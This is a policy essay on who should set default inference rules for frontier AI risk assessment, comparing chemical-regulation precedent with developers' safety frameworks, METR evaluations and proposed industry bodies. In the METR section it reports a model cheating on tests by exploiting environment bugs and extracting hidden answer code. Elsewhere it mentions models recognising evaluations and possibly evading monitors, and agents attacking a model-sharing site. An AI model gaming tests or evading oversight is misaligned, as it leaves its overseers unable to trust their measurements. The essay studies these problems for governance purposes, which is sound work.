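# Who should write the default inference rules for frontier AI risk assessment

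## What a default inference rule is, and what its author decides

A default inference rule, or default, is a conclusion fixed in advance that assessors must draw when evidence about a danger is incomplete, unless specific evidence justifies another. Regulators of toxic chemicals have used such rules for decades. Developers and governments face the same problem with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They have to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or automate AI research itself, and their tests leave much uncertain. The candidates to write defaults for these judgments are individual developers, industry bodies, governments with their AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models), standards organizations, and independent panels of scientists.

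### Defaults in chemical regulation

The classic account of defaults is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government: Managing the Process*, a 1983 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, known as the Red Book. It dealt mainly with cancer. Laboratories give rats or mice very high doses of a chemical and count the tumours, but regulators want to know what far lower doses do to people. No practical experiment can settle that. The largest animal study on record at the time used 24,000 animals and could measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, but agencies often cared about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

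The assessor extends a curve from the doses in the experiment down to real-world doses, and several curves fit the experiment about equally well. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, gives an example. Scientists had used three such curves to estimate the dose of a carcinogenic nitrosamine that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold spread from a single experiment. The chapter uses the term "inference option" for each scientifically plausible way of getting from incomplete data to a conclusion about risk.

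A default is an option chosen before anyone knows which chemical will be assessed. The National Academies' *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment* defines it as the option that appears to be "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary". Assessors choose it on the basis of "risk assessment policy", a mixture of scientific judgement and a decision about how cautious to be. They then use it for the whole series of chemicals, which makes their results comparable. It also stops them from picking, knowingly or not, whichever curve suits a decision somebody has already made about a particular chemical.

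The same worry lies behind the distinction between risk assessment, which estimates how large a danger is, and risk management, which decides what to do about it in light of costs, law and politics. As the National Academies committee pointed out, two agencies can share one assessment and still regulate differently. The problem arises when the wish to regulate, or not to, influences the choice of curve.

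A departure means setting a default aside in a particular case because specific evidence warrants it. In 1994, a second committee collected examples in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*. In one example, several chemicals, including unleaded gasoline, cause kidney tumours in male rats. Under its defaults, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would have treated these chemicals as a cancer hazard for people too. Because the chemicals were economically important, researchers studied the tumours at length and traced them to a protein that male rats produce and that humans do not have in detectable amounts. In 1991 the EPA agreed to disregard such tumours for any chemical that met a list of criteria, and its Science Advisory Board endorsed the policy. Some researchers still thought another mechanism, which could operate in humans, was at least as plausible.

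Every EPA departure from a default that the committee described lowered the estimated risk, although the committee noted that new data could also raise it. This is probably because a firm that sells a chemical has a good reason to fund research that might justify replacing a cautious default, while few people have a comparable reason to fund research that might raise the estimate.

The author of a default therefore also decides how much evidence is needed to set it aside. The 1994 committee observed that a default puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to set it aside, and that burden can be light or nearly impossible to meet. Two American rules from around 1980 both presumed that benign tumours in animals count as evidence that a chemical causes cancer, but they set different conditions for dropping the presumption. A joint group of federal agencies would drop it given "definitive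 evidence" to the contrary, but did not define the phrase. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration required at least two well-conducted studies in each of two mammal species, all running for the animals' full lifetimes, with tissue slides available to the agency and every tumour demonstrably harmless in type or stage. The agency wanted to stop arguing the same question for each new chemical, and conditions this strict would mostly have achieved that.

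### Tests and thresholds for frontier AI

For frontier AI, the tests that stand in for the rat studies are called evaluations. An evaluation gives a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and records how well it does. Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they test for severe risks and what they do about the results. Its central element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations as the main way to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but cautions that they show what a model can do, which is not the same as the risk it poses.

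A test can also understate a model's ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do with more skilful or persistent prompting. Ziosi and colleagues explain that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will, and that small differences in the wording of a prompt can shift the result. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or a weak test, and an assessor cannot tell which from the score alone.

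### One model, three scores

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered a clear example of the problem in June 2026. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the model runs.

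The calculation goes like this, following the description in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It runs the model about eight times on each task. Then it fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time, the curve has the form

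p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · log t − α)),

where α and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The chance of success is one half where log t = α/β, so the horizon is exp(α/β). A handful of long tasks has a large say in where that point falls for a strong model, because strong models pass nearly all the short ones.

METR (2026) found more cheating in runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in those of any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs, and it published the result for each way of counting them.

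The last column of the table compares the results with a threshold of 50 hours, which is invented for this example and is not any developer's or regulator's actual threshold.

| Treatment of a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against the invented 50-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under |
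| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over |
| Counts as a success | over 270 hours | none published | Over |

Every row uses the same model and the same recorded runs, so if a framework required extra safeguards at 50 hours, the scoring convention alone would decide whether Sol needed them. Sol looks unremarkable under the strictest convention. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts its 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

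There is a case for each convention. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, which favours counting a failure, but that understates its ability if it could have done the work honestly without the shortcut. Counting a success makes some sense if the worry is a model that gets its way by any means available, but much less if the worry is whether it can do long research projects, where there is no answer file to steal. Discarding the runs is not neutral, because METR reports that it leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks, and even the longest tasks take a human only about a day. A figure of 71 hours comes from extrapolating a curve well past its data, much as the toxicologists did.

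A rule's author must decide how to use the confidence interval as well as how to treat cheating runs. The Red Book committee asked whether assessors should extrapolate from best estimates or from upper confidence limits, and the same question applies here. Under the standard rule, Sol stays below 50 hours even at the top of its interval. With cheating runs discarded, its best estimate is above 50 hours, but the bottom of the interval is far below. An assessor who required near-certainty before declaring the threshold crossed would therefore clear Sol under either treatment of cheating.

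METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still had to judge how dangerous Sol was, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and so did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework. That judgement seems reasonable, but it involved choosing an inference option, and METR cited no rule fixed in advance for making that choice.

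### Other gaps that call for a default

Cheating is only the most vivid case. At least four other gaps come up in ordinary assessments.

- **A score just below a threshold.** Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. With error bars that wide, "just below" means very little. A default could take the best estimate at face value, or treat the threshold as reached whenever the assessor cannot rule it out.
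- **A model that may recognise a test.** METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment. It took the model's fairly open misbehaviour as a mildly good sign, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR said, it could become more concerned, because they might have learned to evade detection. An assessor needs to know beforehand whether a clean result lowers the estimate of danger or leaves it where it was.
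- **A model that resembles one already released.** Chemists have long compared a new molecule with known carcinogens, and the Red Book committee thought such comparisons best for picking out chemicals to investigate further. There, likeness is a ground for suspicion. In AI assessment it tends to serve as reassurance, on the thought that the earlier model did no great harm. Nothing guarantees that the likeness extends to the dangerous abilities.
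- **Which models to count.** In November 2026 METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7, and METR arrived at 1.9 on the company's own index because it included models not yet released. Thresholds for AI research refer to speed-ups of this kind. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

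The 1994 committee called gaps that no rule covers "missing defaults." Assessors still fill these gaps, but case by case, and a reader may never learn that the assessor made a choice.

### The four jobs of an author

To ask who should "write" the defaults is to ask about four jobs, and different bodies can hold them.

Drafting, the technical part, means setting out the inference options and proposing one. It needs people who can explain how discarding a cheating run changes a fitted curve.

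Adoption gives the draft its force. The Red Book committee distinguished three legal forms that a default can take. A regulation binds both the agency and the firms, and ends debate over the rule. An established procedure binds the agency until it formally revokes it, but a firm can still argue that the rule is wrong, either in general or for its own product. A recommendation binds neither side. For AI, the adopter would decide, by choosing the form, whether a developer may still argue that its model's cheating should not count.

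Approving departures from a default may matter more than drafting or adopting it, given how the EPA's cases turned out. The Red Book committee wanted outside science panels to check that each departure had scientific grounds, though it left the final decision to the agency. If one company drafts a default, adopts it and also approves the exceptions, the rule constrains that company about as much as the company wants it to.

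Revising the rule keeps it current with the science, and its legal form affects how easy that is. To change a regulation, a US agency has to give notice, take public comment and reply to it, just as it did to adopt the regulation. The Red Book committee proposed that an expert board draft the rules and that regulators adopt them after public comment.

Whoever holds these jobs governs people they may never meet. *Default and Inference Options*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, treats policy-based defaults as one way senior officials control the expert staff to whom they delegate decisions. An AI default would similarly control a developer's test team during the week of a launch.

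### Three tests for every candidate

The tests are expertise, independence and speed of revision.

Expertise is the ability to tell a sound inference option from a poor one, and for AI it depends heavily on access to information about the model. OpenAI gave METR answers to a questionnaire about risk and GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the text the model generates while working on a problem. An author who sees only published scores has far less information for judging the options.

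An author is independent if it neither gains nor loses from how a default comes out. Payment is the obvious source of pressure, but control over publication can be another. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol before publication. METR reported that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It also said the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

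Chemical regulation is least reassuring on speed of revision. In 1973 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed guidelines for detecting cancer-causing drug residues in meat, and a decade later it had still not adopted them. METR moves much faster. In January 2026 it enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks (METR 2026), but five months later the suite could not give a reliable figure for Sol.

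## The case for each developer writing its own defaults

Individual developers already write nearly all the defaults in use for frontier AI. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and by December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The argument for leaving the job with developers rests mostly on expertise and speed. A developer has the model, the test data and the people who understand both, and it can rewrite a bad rule in weeks.

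### What the developer has that others lack

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* (April 2026), staff usually rate a model before they add any safeguards. They may retrain it to stop refusing requests. If Meta might release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they also train it further in the dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. Meta keeps some risk tests away from the teams that train the model, so that those teams cannot train it to pass them. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished product can do none of this, and has to guess at the elicitation gap, the difference between what the model does in tests and what it could do.

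Developers also find out which rules do not work, because they have to follow them. Anthropic (2026) lists what went wrong in the first year in its log of policy changes. One rule called for tests that would show a sixfold margin of scaling before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic found that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, and fell back on observation and rough forecasts. It also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. An outside committee might never have learned of either problem, and might have been slower to extend the interval.

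A developer can correct its own rules quickly. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy had an ambiguous threshold for AI research. A reader could take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, when Anthropic meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Readers pointed this out, and Anthropic corrected the text in about five weeks.

Developers add that it is too early for anyone to fix detailed rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Meta likewise keeps no fixed set of evaluations. The developers are probably right about the science. But if nobody can yet fix in advance what to conclude from which evidence, the developer is judging each model as it arrives rather than writing defaults, and the Red Book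 committee wanted to end that practice.

Anthropic itself argues in the same policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough.

### The defaults side by side

The frameworks contain some real defaults, and the table compares those of four developers. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries come from the 2025 editions. OpenAI's may change, as Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

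| Developer and edition | Baseline for judging how much a model helps an attacker | Default when evidence is thin | If rivals take fewer precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | A doubling in the pace of AI progress counts if automation is a plausible cause | Anthropic commits to its stricter, industry-wide measures only when confident that rivals follow them too |
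| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The tools available in 2021 | In practice, OpenAI has treated a threshold as reached when it could not rule this out | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | A world without generative AI | The safety argument stands unless the company deems an update necessary | Google DeepMind may lower security if similar public models have less of it |
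| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | A model that passes simple hacking tests rates "high" until Meta finishes harder ones | Meta no longer asks mainly whether its own model would "uniquely enable" a harm |

Meta's rule for cyberattacks comes closest to a chemical regulator's default. Testers give the model simple hacking puzzles in several categories, with ten attempts at each. If the chance of solving a puzzle within ten attempts stays below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower and requires no harder tests. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not deploy it as planned until more realistic tests are finished. A complete break-in to a simulated corporate network that sets off no alarms, for example, would then confirm the "high" rating.

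The 75% figure is more cautious than it looks. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

Setting this equal to 0.75 gives p ≈ 0.13, so a model that solves a typical puzzle about one time in eight already triggers the harder tests. The rule is less cautious when a model fails the simple puzzles, because it ends testing there on the assumption that Meta's testers drew out everything the model could do.

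Meta has two other defaults of this kind. If its testing cannot rule out "with reasonable confidence" that a model can recognise an evaluation and adapt its behaviour to evade monitors, Meta treats the model as having that ability. Meta also makes a rule of the reassurance by likeness described in Section 1. When staff make a modification that Meta considers minor, the new version inherits the old one's risk rating, even if the change makes it more capable in a dangerous field.

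Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a word or two. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain. The threshold is easier to meet because an expected doubling and a plausible cause are enough, which helps explain how Ajeya Cotra of METR could read a speed-up of 1.9 as a crossing. But her reading doesn't trigger anything, because the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is.

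### "Cannot rule it out, so treat it as reached"

Comparing costs and expected losses shows when it makes sense to treat a threshold as reached on doubt alone. Let q be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the loss they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth having when qL > C, or q > C/L. If the loss would be twenty times the cost, any probability above 5% is enough. "Cannot rule it out" sets a low bar for q without specifying how low.

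In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards while still working out whether the model needed them, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) recount in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, an assistant that carries out tasks on a computer. It rated the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, and explained in the system card (the safety report published with a model) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI also rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, "High" for cybersecurity, and again described the rating as a precaution in the system card.

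A "High" rating requires safeguards before release, which a company would want for many models anyway. A "Critical" rating is far more burdensome. In the passages of OpenAI's framework that METR reproduces, a Critical model needs safeguards even during development, whether or not the company means to release it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to decide whether to apply the default despite that burden. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first Critical model in that field. Two days later it began a limited release, with full cyber abilities restricted to a small group.

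For 25 days, OpenAI accepted some of the burdens that come with crossing a threshold, though it had not established that Astra had crossed it. This is good evidence that a developer can follow a cautious default when doing so is burdensome. It is weaker evidence that the default is binding, because OpenAI described the High ratings as precautions it had chosen to take, and a company can choose differently for its next model.

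Anthropic has handled doubt differently. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, which was close to the analysis it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible compromise, though the company was free to decide how much of the extra work to do.

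Anthropic's finding on Claude Mythos 5 is harder to assess. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The two statements are compatible only because of where Anthropic draws the line. In the July 2026 edition of its policy, a model crosses it by substituting for scarce human expertise. A team with, for instance, millions of dollars and recent PhDs would have to be able to take a new weapon, capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, from design to use without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The conclusion therefore rests on the difference between helping such a team and replacing its missing expert. Nobody can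 test that difference all the way to a weapon's use, so much of the inference depends on expert judgement.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold. In its 2025 edition, which METR quotes, the corresponding threshold was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Mythos 5 would have come much closer to that threshold, and might have crossed it. One of the revisions since then took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the Mythos 5 finding. Its stated purpose was to track the threat more closely, and that may have been the only reason for it. But Anthropic both wrote the threshold and judged whether the model crossed it, and it probably had early results by late May.

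### Measuring a model against its rivals

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. It is easier to estimate than total risk, but the estimate depends a good deal on the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, while a baseline of whatever rivals have already released changes every few months.

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, found that at least six companies used or hinted at the moving baseline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, someone who wants a weapon can use that model, so a developer's own strict safeguards cost money and protect hardly anybody. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards in that situation only if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that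 overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announces the change, and stays more protective than the competitor.

GovAI objects that companies can seldom establish the facts, because they struggle to measure their own models and rivals keep many of their safeguards secret. Even with perfect information, the argument holds only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because two models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone. The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people using such chatbots, whatever competitors do. And if two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is close to 2%.

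The moving baseline also lets risk build up unnoticed. If each new model adds 10% to the risk posed by the last one on the market, and every developer considers 10% too small to matter, the risk nearly doubles after seven releases (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95) without anyone breaking a rule. GovAI points out that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. OpenAI's conditions reduce the problem, particularly the promise to stay above the rival's level, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

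Meta has since moved partly away from this approach. Its 2025 framework based thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a harm that a rival's model could equally cause did not count. The 2026 edition mainly bases them on whether the model would "substantially contribute", which is stricter. In the same revision, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as its response to a critical rating. The change log lists both changes but gives no reasons.

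### What Anthropic changed in its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy made the strictest of the promises to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as requiring the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

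Anthropic had already loosened the conditions for relaxing its own restrictions. In 2023, according to Williams and colleagues, it would do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

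Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 rewrite, dropped the unilateral pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. The policy puts the commitments that depend on competitors in a separate appendix. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not commit to doing so.

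Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. In return, it promises public roadmaps of safety goals, though these goals are explicitly not hard commitments. It also promises regular reports on the overall risk from its models, which it aims to submit to outside review.

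The rewrite changed the burden of persuasion. Before it, the strict rule held unless Anthropic could show that a rival had defected. Now the strict measures apply only if Anthropic is confident that its rivals are complying, so they lapse if nobody knows what the rivals are doing. The argument about competition is serious, but it is an argument that a single company cannot adopt a strict default, however good it is at drafting one.

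### How the frameworks score

The fullest assessment of these documents comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Firm commitments earned higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

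Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve companies would score 54%.

Low marks by the standards of nuclear power are unsurprising in a field this young, as the study acknowledges. It graded documents rather than conduct, and checked whether a framework contained a process without judging how good the process was. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the versions it covered, 2.2 and the 2025 text respectively. SaferAI had helped to write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.

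Defaults belong to risk analysis, so that group is the most relevant. The median score there was 17%, and even the composite of best provisions reached 39%, the lowest of the four groups. No company scored 25% or more on defining its acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could check. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for this may not exist yet, whereas in governance companies are failing to adopt practices that other industries have used for years. If so, having someone other than the developers write the defaults would not by itself produce better analysis, though it might still help with governance. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators publish without interference, which is the problem METR ran into with OpenAI's approval of its post on Sol.

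The study also found that companies sometimes made a default vaguer without explaining why. Google DeepMind had described its AI-research threshold as a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, over the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 changed this to an acceleration over "historical rates", with no number or dates. An assessor could have tested a model against the older wording, but the newer wording leaves the company to decide what it means.

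A harsher criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, but developers treat them as an upper bound. They illustrate this by inserting missing words into the companies' sentences, so that Google DeepMind's models that "pose" severe risks become models that the company *assesses* to pose them. The added words show that developers assume by default that a model lacks any ability the test missed.

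Collman and colleagues find a similar default in what the frameworks leave out. Anthropic had explained that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. They argue that a company could justify omitting a danger by showing that its probability is below a stated figure, but that not understanding the danger doesn't show this. In practice, the omission treats the risk as zero. They want developers to publish numerical estimates that include unknown dangers, even if the numbers are guesses, so that others can dispute them.

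The essay covers editions up to March 2025, and some of it is out of date. Meta's provisional "high" rating and OpenAI's precautionary ones both allow for the possibility that a test missed something. Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to quantify risk across its deployed models. The essay's complaint about omitted dangers is less outdated, and it does not depend on the essay's view that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, which many readers will not share.

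### California's SB 53

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, and GovAI notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws, including California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. They must describe how they define and assess the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In the passage METR quotes, the thresholds are each developer's own, and the legislature does not set their level, choose the tests or tell assessors what to conclude from an uncertain score.

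A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues caution that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The state therefore gives legal force to a default that the company writes and can later revise. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise that they "will" run a test is much easier to break than a statement that they "may consider" running it.

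It can also matter which of a developer's documents the law covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. It published one of these frameworks in December 2025, but SaferAI's researchers graded the voluntary policy instead because they found it more comprehensive.

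## The case for an industry body

An industry body would let developers jointly adopt a strict default that none of them will adopt alone. Supporters also argue that such a body would pool what each firm has learned and could start work sooner than a legislature. In 2026 the idea went from an essay to a named plan in about ten weeks, but the plan left out the government supervision that the essay had called for.

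### What firms gain by writing rules together

Anthropic promises to follow its stricter, industry-wide measures only when it is confident that rivals follow them too. Some simple algebra shows how confident a firm in that position has to be. Suppose it gains B if everybody follows a strict default, loses D if it alone does so, and breaks even if it ignores the default. If p is the probability that its rivals comply, following the default pays when

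pB > (1 − p)D, or p > D / (B + D).

If a firm loses four times as much by being the only careful one as it gains when every firm is careful, it should be careful only if it is more than 80% sure that its rivals will be too. It can hardly be that sure on its own, because rivals keep many of their safeguards secret. An industry body that inspected every member and reported who was complying could raise that confidence without punishing anyone.

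This works only if a firm has nothing to gain by cheating while the others comply. Otherwise, the body needs penalties as well as information. Let G be the gain from secretly weakening the rules, d the chance that the body finds out, and F the penalty. The penalty deters cheating when dF > G. If a firm would earn $200 million by launching a month early and had a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million. California's SB 53 allows nothing close to that. The labs' public statements suggest that they would comply if they could trust each other, but a firm that meant to cheat would make the same statements.

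The argument from expertise is easier to check. Stelling and colleagues combined the best provisions from existing frameworks, and the composite scored well above any real framework. Firms could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other, though less on risk analysis. A common rule would also make results comparable. If every lab had to count cheating attempts the same way, a regulator could at least compare their figures.

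An industry body could be set up faster than a federal law could pass, because it needs only its founders' agreement. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged in November that the prospects for a federal law within a few months "look grim", though far from zero. Firms also have a selfish reason to want rules in place early. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow.

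### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs already have a joint body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members pay for it and, with some philanthropists, have also put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research.

In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on implementing frontier safety frameworks, covering capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessment. The reports are useful to anyone writing a framework, but they mostly describe emerging practices among the members, and very little in them works as a default.

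For example, "Developers commonly switch off a model's refusals before testing it" would describe common practice. "If a developer has not switched off the refusals, assessors must treat the score as a lower bound" would set a default, because it fixes what the assessor concludes. The Forum could publish that default now, but it has no power to make members follow it. In the Red Book's terms, its reports are recommendations at most.

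The Forum seems to have done little to harmonise its members' frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all belong to it, yet the framework editions compared in Section 2 use four different baselines for measuring a model's added risk. A common baseline would be one of the easier things for the members to agree on.

### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would create this standards body under federal oversight, and industry would provide most of the money. He wants it to have a large budget to hire top researchers and pay for the computing power that testing needs.

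The body would first choose benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Models below the thresholds, from startups or universities for example, would be exempt. Labs with frontier-class models would voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests.

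Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first. That seems about right, given how quickly METR's enlarged test suite fell behind. The labs would help develop the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them.

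Hassabis covers the testing in some detail but says very little about inference. A model has to "pass", but he does not explain what the body should conclude when the confidence interval straddles the pass mark, or when the model cheats or seems to recognise the test. These are the cases where a default matters. He also leaves open who decides that the protocol is robust enough to become mandatory. If the labs have a large say in that decision, they help choose when the rules start to bind them.

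### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model for an industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private nonprofit that runs on member fees and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, monitors markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes.

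FINRA has power because the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public to belong, so a firm that dislikes a rule cannot just leave. Under FINRA's by-laws, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it, and small, mid-sized and large firms each elect their own representatives.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC authority over FINRA. FINRA files its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and approves or rejects most of them. The SEC can also add or delete FINRA rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA fines or expels can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In the terms of Section 1, FINRA drafts the rules, the SEC adopts them, and both decide individual cases.

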